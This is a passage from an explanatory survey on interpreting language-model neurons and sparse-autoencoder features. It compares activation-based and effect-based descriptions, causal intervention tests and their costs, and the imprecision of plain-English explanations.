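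Transluce had chosen its published explanations of the neurons by simulation score, and they predicted activations well but effects poorly. They did best on the input test, at 89.8%, but passed the output test only 39.0% of the time, not far above the 33% expected from guessing. The neurons may also have been hard to test, since even the descriptions based on effects passed less than half the time.

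A feature's meaning can depend on both its inputs and its effects. One feature in the study activates mainly on sentences about business and competition, and it promotes the concept of war. Neither fact alone describes the feature well, but together they suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the two kinds of description by hand for 100 features whose descriptions had passed both tests. The descriptions were similar in 41% of cases and had no clear relation in 13%. In the rest, they described different parts of one meaning, or the description of effects was more general.

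Effects on the output can also help explain features that seem dead. The researchers took 1,850 Gemma features with no recorded activations, which a test that starts from activating texts could not have scored. They then wrote new prompts using the tokens these features promote. In the model's main internal state, 62% of the features activated on at least one prompt, but only 9% did in another part of each layer.

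Descriptions based on tokens cannot easily express some features, such as one that tracks position in a text, because no word stands for position. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also found their output test fairly noisy, so its results are more reliable when averaged over many features than for a single feature.

### Recent interventions and their cost

Studies from 2026 still find features whose activations and effects do not match. In *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), AI agents tried to find the features for given concepts, including Portuguese. The researchers added the direction of each agent's chosen feature to the subject model's internal state while it responded to six prompts, including a request for a short poem and a multiplication problem. Three agents had found the same feature as the experts, and it made the model answer in fluent Portuguese. Four other agents chose features whose activations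 correlated with Portuguese, but adding them produced no Portuguese on any prompt.

A failed intervention can also mean that the researchers chose the wrong strength. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) raises the possibility that the right strength, or "sweet spot", differs by feature and perhaps by layer. Too little amplification may have no visible effect, and too much can make the text incoherent.

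Unlike Paulo and colleagues, *Many Are My Names* (2026) sets the strength of the intervention by adding or subtracting twice the feature's highest recorded activation. This is simple and keeps the intervention in proportion to the feature's normal range. But the same multiple may barely affect the output for one feature and overwhelm it for another, which would make it less fair to compare how easy their effects are to describe.

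Causal tests also take more computation, because the subject model has to run again for every intervention. Once researchers have recorded a feature's activations, they can run detection without the subject model. The output test by Gur-Arieh and colleagues needs 36 new texts per feature, and *Many Are My Names* uses 72. At 72 texts each, testing the 16 million features that Gao and colleagues found in GPT-4 would take more than a billion texts. Causal tests are therefore more practical for a sample of features, or for the few that someone plans to change.

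### Whether English is precise enough

Researchers have to decide exactly what an explanation claims before they can test it by intervention. Huang and colleagues doubt that ordinary language is precise enough for this. One of OpenAI's explanations is "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which leaves unclear whether the neuron should activate on a question mark. Another mentions pizza and "related food items", which could mean Italian food, pizza ingredients or both. More than 30% of OpenAI's explanations contain the phrase "related to".

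People usually resolve such questions by asking each other what they meant, but a researcher with 300,000 finished explanations can't do that. Explainers could write in a restricted form of English with fixed meanings, but Huang and colleagues argue that readers would need training to understand it, so an existing formal language, such as a programming language, might be better. However, formal explanations can leave out a lot, as n-gram patterns do.

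Vague explanations can still help researchers find hypotheses to test, as Huang and colleagues accept. A researcher studying how a model handles food could search the explanations for "pizza", then examine the neurons that come up. OpenAI's explanations predicted activations much better than randomly assigned ones, so the search would probably find some neurons that respond to food. But on most of the intervention tasks, neurons chosen by their explanations had no more effect than randomly chosen ones, so the researcher would still need to test whether the model uses those neurons.
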